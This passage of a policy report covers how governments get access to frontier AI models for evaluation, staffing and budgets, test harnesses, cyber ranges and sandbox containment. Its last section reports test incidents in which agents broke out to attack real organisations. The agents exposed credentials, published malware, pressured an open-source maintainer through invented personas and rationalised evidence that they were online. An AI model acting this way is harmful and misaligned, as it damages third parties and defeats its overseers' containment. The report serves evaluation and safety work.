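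The NSA wants access to models from more than five developers. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models", as DiMolfetta reported. He did not say whether any company had shown the agency an unreleased system. By "access" he could have meant using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving one for security testing. An agency can use a model through the company's service for years without learning much about its limits, so Kosiba's remark is better evidence of the NSA's ambition than of its ability to evaluate models.

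Breaking Defense (2026) reports that under the June US executive order, a company can decline to hand a model over early, but the NSA will assess the model whether or not the company agrees. If the company declines, the NSA may have to test the model through its public interface, where filters can make a capable model look weak. A refusal could therefore lead to a wrong classification that favours the company.

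### Access by purchase and by download

An agency that buys a system can bargain for access, and it should do so before it signs, while the seller still wants the contract. ExecutiveGov describes how CAISI has worked with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, to give agencies test methods and measurement tools for use before and after they deploy AI through a shared platform called USAi. The annual US defence act for 2026 requires testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies host on classified systems, as well as secure places to evaluate them, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. Standards of this kind tell an agency how to test, but they may not oblige a seller to co-operate. The contract has to do that, and the levels of access suggest what to put in it:

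- The agency may test the exact version it will receive, with its own staff and data, before it accepts delivery. It may test again after every update, and the seller must give notice of updates.
- The seller discloses the standing instructions, tools and settings around the model, since these can change performance a good deal even when the model stays the same.
- The agency keeps complete logs, and the seller hands over its own test reports.
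- An independent evaluator may do the testing and report its findings without the seller's approval.
- The tested version stays available long enough for someone to repeat the test.

The last of these is harder to secure than it looks. DiMolfetta reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the summer's export control dispute, although the agency was a customer and the dispute was between the company and the rest of the government. A copy on the agency's own computers would protect better against interruptions than a contract for a service that the company runs.

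Downloading an open-weight model is the simplest way to get access, and that access doesn't expire. Evaluators can fine-tune the model or study its internals without the developer watching. CAISI, for instance, has examined the Chinese model DeepSeek. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) explains that developers who publish a model's weights do not necessarily publish the code and data behind them, so evaluators may not be able to examine those.

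Evaluators who rely on downloading an open-weight model can get it only once everyone else can, and nobody can recall the copies. This makes testing before release more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, yet in early August 2026 the White House told major developers that its voluntary programme would leave open-weight models out. On the same day the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. The NSA and CAISI can still test such models after release, but the programme offers no early look at American models that people all over the world may soon be altering.

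### The European Commission's legal power

The European Union can compel access, at least on paper. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, either to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, if the information already gathered is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks across the Union. Providers must give the access requested or face fines, according to the summary in the Commission's *Article 92*. The detailed rules came into force on 10 August 2026.

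The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows deeper access than CAISI or AISI is known to have by agreement. The Commission must first adopt a decision that sets out the technical means, the parts of the system it wants to reach and a time limit. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and everything the provider's own employees can see. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

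The Commission may appoint outside experts after checking their ownership, funding, staff, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must protect what they learn, and the provider may object to an expert if it gives reasons. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds on first examination that a provider has broken the Act and sees a risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market while it prepares a case.

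How well this works in practice is much less certain. The power belongs to a regulator, so it does not automatically serve the security agencies that need to know what a hostile user could do with a model. It may also conflict with American law. In the spring Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. A European order to hand over a model's weights could force a company to break one government's rules to obey another's. When the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, a month after the new rules took effect, the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with the company and did not mention a legal demand.

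### What developers fear, and the protections on offer

Developers worry most about theft. Fine-tuning and filter tests can produce a guide to bypassing the safeguards. The output probabilities that help evaluators study rare behaviour can also reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that an evaluator with full access could reconstruct some of the parameters. They consider deliberate misuse or leaks by evaluators unlikely. A body that tests several companies' models may also unintentionally pass know-how from one company to another.

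Companies also fear delay and disclosure. Their engineers have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest. An embarrassing finding may reach customers or the press. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises companies on the June order, notes that the order leaves the details of its promised protections to negotiation. The firm also warns that foreign developers may get into trouble at home if they submit a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

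Other industries have long dealt with versions of this problem. Auditors get temporary accounts, see only what their task requires, and may have to read documents in a supervised room. For AI, the most useful protection may be a connection that lets evaluators examine or alter a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Nondisclosure agreements and records of who opened which file are the other usual protections.

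Logging an evaluator's access protects the developer if the evaluator is careless, but it also lets the developer see what the evaluator asked. For this reason, AISI asks companies not to log its sessions, and the Commission can order that logging be turned off. A reasonable compromise would be for the evaluating body or a third party to keep the log and open it only if something leaks.

An agency that uses a model to look for flaws in its own network may reveal those flaws to the company running the model. One open question in ENISA's negotiations was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the agency used Mythos, according to people familiar with the talks, cited in Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

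A technical solution would let the developer and the evaluator each keep their material private. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for this purpose. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the aim is to measure AI systems properly even when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. The methods come from cryptography and secure hardware. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, and a secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into. The developer could load its model and the evaluator its questions, and only the scores would come out. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports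 an earlier trial of the approach.

These methods aren't ready to replace ordinary access. Charnock and colleagues think they must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate, and a secure enclave still needs all the parties online at once. The methods also suit a fixed set of questions, which can run in a sealed process, much better than a test in which an expert has to see one answer before deciding what to ask next. If the evaluators can't see the model, they need some other proof that the developer loaded the right one.

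### Whether voluntary access is enough

Supporters of voluntary access can point to results. Five leading developers have signed agreements with CAISI, and they often supply versions of their models without safeguards, which no American law requires. The Business Software Alliance, an industry body, welcomed the May agreements and praised CAISI for bringing companies together on a voluntary basis, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. A company that wants the test to succeed is also more likely to help beyond what an order would require, for example by lending an engineer to fix a broken connection on a Sunday.

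When a developer declined to give access, the White House had mainly publicity and political pressure to use. In late June 2026 it was publicly urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Access can also be slow when a developer offers it. Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May, but the agency received Mythos 5 only in September, after months of argument over terms and a White House restriction on foreign use. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) cites one unnamed person as saying that AISI did not get it either. Together with AISI's 17 days without new American models that month, this suggests that even the best-connected foreign evaluator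 depends on decisions in Washington as well as on the companies.

A developer may also agree to testing but allow very little time for it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing question sets and find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely build a new test, repair one that fails, or repeat a surprising result. If they make an error, they are likely to have missed an ability. The American order's window of up to 30 days would barely fit 20 working days, and only if the company offered all of it.

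Longer access brings another problem. A model can change a good deal in the last month before release, so evaluators may have tested a version that no one will ever use. Most of these changes are innocent, but they can still mean that the findings don't apply to the released model. The developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if any of the numbers change, and give evaluators the fingerprint of the released model for comparison. Matching codes would show that the weights were the same, but not that the filters and tools around them were. If the codes differed, the evaluators would have to test again after release, which CAISI's agreements allow.

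Voluntary access works reasonably well while developers see some benefit in it and have good relations with the government. It is least dependable when a company is in a dispute with the government, under pressure to release, or worried about what the tests will find, which is when the government most needs the results. A legal power to require access, held in reserve, would help with refusals and short deadlines, especially if officials seldom had to use it, but it would apply only to developers who do business under the government's jurisdiction.

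## The technical staff an evaluating body needs

Even generous access helps an evaluating body little if none of its staff know how to use it. A developer might allow a month of fine-tuning, but evaluators who have never trained a large model would spend much of that month learning how.

### Who does what in one evaluation

When officials want to know whether a new frontier model would help a criminal gang break into hospital networks, the work starts with someone who knows the agency's business, such as an analyst who has followed these gangs for years. The analyst can tell the testers how skilled the gang members are, what tools they already have, and what officials would do differently if the model would help the gang. Without that advice, testers tend to measure whatever is easiest.

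A subject expert, here someone whose job is breaking into networks, turns the question into tasks. The expert picks the steps where real intruders get stuck, then solves each one to prove that a solution exists and to measure how long a skilled person needs. A question about weapons would call for a biologist, a chemist or a nuclear engineer instead. Subject experts also mark the answers that no program can, for example by judging whether a proposed laboratory procedure would work.

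Machine-learning engineers write the evaluation harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, runs it, scores it and keeps the record. A harness that cuts off long replies, or expects commands in a format the model has never seen, can give a capable model a score of zero, so the engineers spend much of their time looking for such faults.

Elicitation specialists then try to raise the score. IFP, a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work after the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, points out that results increasingly depend on the software around a model, so finding the most a model can do takes experimentation. Someone also has to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

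A statistician decides beforehand how many times to run each task. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, it will fail ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.26. Ten straight failures therefore can't rule out a model that succeeds one time in four. Ruling out a success rate above 3% takes about 100 straight failures, and even 3% may worry officials, because a gang can attack many hospitals.

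Infrastructure and security engineers build the isolated network, find enough computing power to run the attempts in parallel, and keep the model and the test questions from leaking. If some of the questions are secret, the engineers also have to get the model working on classified machines.

In a small body, one person may do several of these jobs. Engineering and elicitation go together well, but elicitation and scoring are a worse combination, because someone who has spent two weeks trying to get a model to solve a task is badly placed to judge whether its solution counts.

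NIST's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, shows which of these people a government expects to hire. It includes 34 more posts for CAISI, among them five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and four research engineers, but only two senior specialists in cyber offence and two physical scientists. None of the job titles is in biology or statistics, though the two data scientists may cover the statistics. IFP expects CAISI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The centre would then not have to compete for rare experts, but its timetable would depend on departments with other priorities.

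### Headcounts and budgets

| Body | Staff | Money | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | AISI's website, undated |
| CAISI (US) | 20 to 30 full-time | Up to $10 million for the year | Staff March 2026; money fiscal 2026 |
| CAISI, as requested | 34 more posts | $27 million for the year | Fiscal 2027 |
| Singapore's institute | No figure | $39 million in total | 2024 |
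| Canada's institute | No figure | $36 million in total | 2024 |

The CAISI headcount and the figures for Singapore and Canada come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood that the America First Policy Institute published on 31 March 2026. On the same basis of total commitments, they put Britain's spending at more than $330 million and CAISI's at $30 million since 2024.

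Estimates of CAISI's current budget differ because people count different things. Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and let "up to" $10 million of it go to the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. In April 2026, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) treated the full $10 million as allocated. NIST counts a base of $11 million. IFP counts about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that is spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

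The request for 2027 would more than double any of these except IFP's. A NIST presentation of 16 June 2026 puts it at $28 million, $1 million more than the budget document (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). By then House appropriators had proposed $725.4 million for all of NIST's laboratory programmes, down from the $843.9 million enacted for 2026, so an increase for CAISI would have to come out of a smaller total. On 8 November, five weeks into the new fiscal year, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million.

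In the request, NIST promised to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, rising to 12 a year from 2029, and four in 2027 without it. CAISI had stopped publishing such reports by the time the fiscal year began, so Congress may find it hard to tell what the increase has bought.

Officials and outside researchers have said that CAISI could use a larger budget. In January 2026 the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Salvador and colleagues recommend $50 million to $100 million. IFP estimates $26 million for a limited centre that runs basic evaluations and $84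 million for one that can do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, including work on standards, incident response and foreign competition.

### An illustrative staffing calculation

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why headcount matters. A body has six subject teams of three people, and each team spends three weeks on every new model, so one model takes 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 person-weeks. Testing 40 models a year takes 2,160 person-weeks. If each person works 40 weeks a year, the body needs 54 people for this testing alone, and more to write new tests.

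That is about half of AISI's technical staff. CAISI could not do it with the people it had in March 2026. Twenty-five of them testing full time would get through about 18 models a year, and they have many other duties.

Under IFP's cost model, the 54 testers would cost $27 million to $29 million a year, roughly the administration's whole request for CAISI in 2027. IFP assumes $350,000 a year for each technical post, including overheads, and one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. It then adds 10% for other costs, and on top of that 10% for contracts and 8% for computing.

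Even 54 people would struggle when releases come close together. They make up three teams in each subject, so if four models arrive in the same week, the fourth waits three weeks for a team and takes another three to test. Those six weeks exceed the 30 days the June executive order allows.

An evaluating body can reduce the total work by first deciding which models need a full evaluation. If ten of the 40 models get one, and three generalists spend a week checking each of the other 30, the work falls to 630 person-weeks, or about 16 people. The saving depends on choosing the right models, but an update that looks minor can make a model much more capable in one subject.

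This leaves out writing new tests. IFP argues that a good test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so a body could hire its engineers early and later move them to running evaluations. That looks optimistic, at least for cyber tests, because a model solved AISI's December network the first time AISI used it.

### Pay, clearances and turnover

In 2025, the top salary was $195,200 on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most American civil servants, and $250,600 on the Executive Schedule, which covers a small number of senior posts. Salvador and colleagues compare these limits with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The gap is wider for the technical posts NIST wants to create, for which it budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 each. IFP thinks CAISI's scientists and engineers need at least the top General Schedule salary, and that senior researchers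 need more.

Bonuses help only a little. Agencies can normally pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, which would take someone at the 2025 ceiling to $244,000. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can approve 50%, but total pay may not exceed $250,600 unless OPM also grants "critical position pay". The Pentagon can already hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the usual rules and pay them more than the normal range. Salvador and colleagues want other agencies to have a similar power for up to 20 AI experts each. The argument for special pay scales is that a few outstanding people can make an evaluation much better, and a weak evaluation of a dangerous model costs far more than their salaries. But pay limits protect the public from favouritism, and a special scale may cause resentment among colleagues who do equally difficult work.

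A government body also offers its staff things that a company doesn't. AISI promises its staff priority access to publicly funded computing from programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, and early access to leading models. An evaluator there can compare unreleased systems from rival developers, which nobody inside one company can do.

Hiring is slow even when the pay is acceptable. Federal agencies ordinarily have to rank candidates formally, and managers are cautious because they find it hard to dismiss someone who performs badly. OPM lets agencies skip most of the procedure for technical AI jobs through 2028. Salvador and colleagues think this makes it easier to choose among candidates but does little to attract them. In its budget, NIST assumes that its 34 new posts will deliver only 25 full-time years of work in the first year.

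Security clearances add a further wait and shrink the pool of candidates. According to the brief by Salvador and colleagues, most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals. If this is right, many of the most experienced people would have difficulty getting an American clearance, which normally requires citizenship. An evaluating body can reduce the problem by having uncleared staff build the harness and write open tests, while a small cleared group adds the secret questions and reads the results. The drawback is that the engineers who understand the harness best can't see why it fails on a classified task.

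Turnover does the most damage in a small body. CAISI, for example, lost two directors in 2026. When a team of three loses one member, it may lose the only person who remembers why the testers excluded a certain task. Written records help, and so does a core of permanent staff who overlap with those on short contracts.

### Fellows, secondees and reservists

Most of the remedies tried so far bring people in for a limited time. In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, with planned cohorts of 1,000 fellows who do technical work at federal agencies for one to two years, usually in teams of 30 to 40 under managers from the private sector. Salvador and colleagues report that the programme drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though that figure doesn't measure how many applicants could run an evaluation. They want OPM to give CAISI preferential access to the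 fellows. A two-year fellow might be very useful in a role that resembles work in industry, such as harness engineering, but much less useful in one that takes a year to learn.

Secondments suit subject experts better. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost with the employer. The expert keeps a permanent job and returns to it knowing what the government needs. Civilian agencies lack the Pentagon's separate exchange programme with private companies.

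The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people outside government who would help when needed (Section 5). The text doesn't specify the reserve's size, its members' pay, or whether they get clearances in advance. The memorandum also tells agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers, and it orders a training curriculum for existing national security staff. Training may be the most practical way to get technical staff who know the agency's work, because existing staff are already cleared.

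A reserve is attractive because an evaluating body may need, for example, a uranium chemist for only three weeks a year. Salvador and colleagues sketch a similar scheme in which experts keep their private jobs and serve as "special government employees" for up to 130 days a year, with $100 million for the Pentagon to cover pay and clearances. At 130 days, or 26 working weeks, each, about two people could do the 54 person-weeks of testing for one model in the calculation above, but few will give that much time. The experts in greatest demand may also be the hardest to get in a crisis, since their own employers will want them then too.

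### Evaluators from the companies they test

People who have worked for leading developers are valuable because they know how a model's training might hide an ability and which of a company's assurances to question. An evaluating body that refused to hire them would have to learn this from the outside. The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies heavily on former developer staff. Its chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI also has a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

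An evaluator who owns shares in a developer could lose money by reporting a serious fault in its model, or make money by finding one in a rival's. US federal employees may not work on matters that affect their own financial interests, so an expert who joins an evaluating body may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Salvador and colleagues list this among the reasons that AI experts hesitate to join the government. They are probably right that it deters experts, but the rule protects the credibility of every result, and relaxing it would give developers an easy way to dismiss unwelcome findings.

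The same law counts an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, so a reservist on one developer's payroll could not normally help to test that developer's models without a waiver. Testing a competitor's models would raise much the same problem. University staff are easier to use, though many consult for companies.

An evaluator who sells shares in AI companies can still be loyal to a former employer or hope for a job at a company under test. The hope of a job may matter more, since an evaluator on a two-year contract knows that those companies are the most likely next employers. Sensible rules would keep new staff off their former employer's models for at least a year, require them to report job offers, and have someone with no link to the company check the scores. Small bodies will find these rules hardest to follow. With three teams in each subject, a manager can move an evaluator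 who has a conflict of interest to another model, but in a body with one team per subject, the same step removes a third of its expertise.

An industry background can also count against someone for political reasons, as it may have for the former Anthropic researcher who briefly directed CAISI in April.

### Contracting out the tests

NIST plans to contract out much of CAISI's work. Its requested increase includes about $5.1 million for research contracts and other services from outside government, almost exactly as much as for the new staff's salaries and benefits. IFP would budget contracts at only 10% of staff and overhead costs, but it thinks outsiders can do much of the work on detecting backdoors. It would also assign few CAISI staff to general capability tests because industry already does them well.

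Contractors can start quickly, pay market salaries and bring skills that a government body needs only occasionally. But the companies that are best at writing tests often have AI developers as customers. Scale AI, for example, has produced a chemistry benchmark and also supplies training data to developers. Such a firm has commercial reasons not to embarrass its clients, and its staff may know the answers to test questions that a developer would want to see. If a contractor writes the tasks and the scoring rules, government staff may also, over time, end up reporting a number without knowing what the test misses, and they will struggle to fix the test when the contract ends.

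IFP wants CAISI to run and review general capability tests even when industry writes them, so that the government can check the results independently. For that, a contract has to give the evaluating body full ownership of the questions, code and scoring records. It should also bar the contractor from using the questions in other work, and from selling related services to the developers under test while the contract lasts. The body still needs a few people who could have written the test themselves, because only they can tell whether it is good.

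## Building realistic test environments and keeping them contained

Testers need an environment that a model can attack without hurting anyone. It has to resemble a real network closely enough for the results to be informative, and it has to stop a persistent agent from reaching anything outside. In 2026, agents attacked real organisations and people from test environments that a private testing firm and the British government's own institute had built.

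### One test from start to finish

To test whether a new model could take over a company's network, testers first write a task with a starting point, such as an ordinary employee's login on one machine, and a goal that a program can check. The usual goal is a flag, a piece of text hidden on a protected machine. A model that returns the right text has almost certainly reached that machine, so nobody has to judge whether its answer is good enough.

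Next the testers build the environment from virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and add the accounts, files and security flaws the task needs. A boundary called a sandbox separates these machines from the testers' own systems. They should start each run with a fresh copy, because anything one attempt leaves behind could help the next.

The evaluation harness then connects the model to the environment. AISI released its harness, Inspect, as open source in 2024. AISI's *Blog* (2026) lists Inspect's main functions as prompt engineering, tool use, multi-turn conversations, and grading by another model. In a cyber test, the harness sends the model the task and a description of the tools, such as a command line and a network scanner. If the model's reply contains a command, the harness runs it on a machine inside the sandbox and returns the output, and the model writes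 its next command. This can go on for hundreds of turns, until the model submits a flag, gives up or uses up its computing budget.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into action. The harness is therefore a good place to stop a dangerous command, provided the testers have written a check that runs before the command. AISI added a toolkit for sandboxing agents to Inspect in August 2025.

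The harness also keeps the log, which should hold every message, command and output, along with the exact version of the model and its settings. Evaluators need the log to see how a model found the flag, because the score only records whether it did. One agent may have exploited the intended weakness, while another found a password left in a file by mistake. Logs take a long time to read when a single run can last more than a day. AISI has released Inspect Scout, which analyses transcripts, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

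At the end of each run, a program scores the model by comparing its submitted flag with the real one or, on a longer task, counting the steps it completed. The testers repeat the run as often as their statistician advises.

Shared testing software makes it easier for another institute to repeat a test, and AISI has published dozens of ready-made evaluations for that purpose. AISI can keep its sensitive questions private and still let outsiders check the software for faults.

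### What a cyber range adds

Evaluators have long relied on single puzzles that are easy to build and mark, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any at that level.

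Puzzle scores can overstate or understate a model's ability to attack a real network. Each puzzle tests one skill, and the solver knows that a weakness exists and roughly where to look. An intruder in a real network has to link dozens of steps across many machines. A model with a 90% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps, and only one try at each, would complete all of them about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). But real networks often allow another route or another try, so the model could do much better than that.

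A cyber range tests a model on the whole chain of steps in an attack. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers can count the steps a model completes, so even a failed attempt produces a useful result. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. These figures imply that its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps, so most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three completed runs.

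In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had now finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Decoder explains that the improved Mythos result came from a later version of the model, which Anthropic had also given to its partners. With only ten attempts per model, the margin of error is wide, and a larger computing budget would probably have raised the scores.

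AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the result gave almost no information about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Designers can still test the later steps when a model gets stuck early by starting some runs beyond the obstacle.

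By May, AISI's cyber tests had become too easy to measure further progress by the strongest models well. A body that takes months to build a range may therefore get useful results from it only briefly, and needs to start building the next one before models solve the current one.

"The Last Ones" also lacks the active defenders and defensive tools that protect a real company, so a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts that would bring in a security team. It also gives the model network access at the start, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks on its own once it had access. AISI planned harder ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and real-time response, but its December network still had no security team. Human defenders are hard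 to add because they would have to be on duty for every run, and their reactions would vary, making scores harder to compare.

### A harness for three kinds of network

AISI runs most of its tests on its own research platform, but defence and intelligence agencies need to test AI on classified networks, some of which have no outside connection. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to supply an evaluation harness that works in all of these environments. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* describes the programme, MYSTIC DEPOT.

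The agencies wanted to test any vendor's system against criteria the government sets, and to use the same harness across many programmes. They asked for a connection to the model, an engine that runs the tests, a scoring system, a reporting system, and monitoring that automatically takes in and evaluates new models. They also wanted automated attacks on the model's safeguards and a repeatable way to simulate poor or broken communications. Subject experts would be able to compare the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In a separate part of the call, the agencies asked for benchmarks that suit unclassified, secret and top secret work and that vendors would find hard to game.

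On an unclassified network, the harness can send questions to a vendor's model over the internet, so the agency can test a new version on the day it comes out. The harness has to keep sensitive questions out of the vendor's logs. It also has to record exactly which version answered, because the vendor may change the model between runs.

To offer a model on a classified cloud, the vendor has to install it in a data centre approved for secrets. The installed version may be older than the public one, and the harness has to test the installed version. If the test questions contain secrets, the logs are secret too, so only cleared staff can read them.

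A harness must meet the most requirements when it runs on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any other. Staff have to carry in the model, the test software and every library the software depends on, and check all of it for malicious code. A harness that downloads even one small package at startup will not run. If a second model marks the answers, it has to fit on the local computers as well. Vendors who refuse to hand over a copy of their model can't take part, which favours open-weight models.

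The same model may score differently in these three environments because the hardware, settings or computing budget differs. The agencies could check for this by running one set of unclassified questions in all three and comparing the results before they trust any score on the secret questions.

Disconnecting a test network protects the outside world from an agent, but it does not protect secrets on the same network. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had sandboxed on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. On a classified network, the test harness therefore needs its own machines, with no path to the files that analysts use.

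### Tests that reached real organisations

Test designers should plan containment from the start, along with the task and the scoring. They have to specify what the agent may access, build a boundary that holds when the agent tries to get past it, check the boundary before every run, and arrange to stop any run in which the agent crosses it. The tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026 lacked at least one of these measures.

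Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real organisations' systems. These runs affected three organisations. The worst case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

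All six runs took place in environments from Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for leading developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. Nobody had properly checked the connection beforehand, and there was no live monitoring of the runs.

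Anthropic at first called this closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but its later assessment was harsher (Anthropic, 2026). Its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, in tests by the same partner. Anthropic then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to a second automated review, and found no other incidents as serious. It also concluded that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of one transcript with clearer signs that the network was real, the model, Mythos 5, still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

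That finding means testers can't rely on a model to notice that a test has reached the real world, even if the model would behave well once it knew. Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an incident in the firm's own testing. Irregular runs thousands of simulations for each release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. For a scenario that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data, its engineers invented a company name. They normally check such names, but this one matched the address of a little-known real website. The instructions included the simulated target's addresses, and nearly all the runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models attacked the real site.

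Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a firm that ran 10,000 simulations would still have a 63% chance of at least one incident. Irregular also says the issue originated in a single scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario.

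Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, so one supplier's mistake affected several customers. A government that contracts out its tests runs the same risk. It would need its contractor to answer the questions in a letter to Meta published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026): which standards governed isolation, network restrictions and monitoring, whether anyone had followed them, and when the company first detected the activity.

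Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck invented names before each run, because people register new websites all the time. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the firm had cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process.

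In AISI's incident, by contrast, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

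Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The rate was far higher than Irregular's, but AISI's agents all had an open connection, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Giving each run a fresh copy of the environment doesn't keep runs independent if agents can leave things for each other outside it.

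AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online, which its technical report lists as a possible factor, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI also had no monitor designed for the evaluation. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had considered the risk of open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

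Since then, AISI has decided to require staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is building tighter network controls into its ranges, introducing monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task can be solved in the intended way. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. On 1 October it published an update on the changes and the work still to do.

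### How much of the outside world to let in

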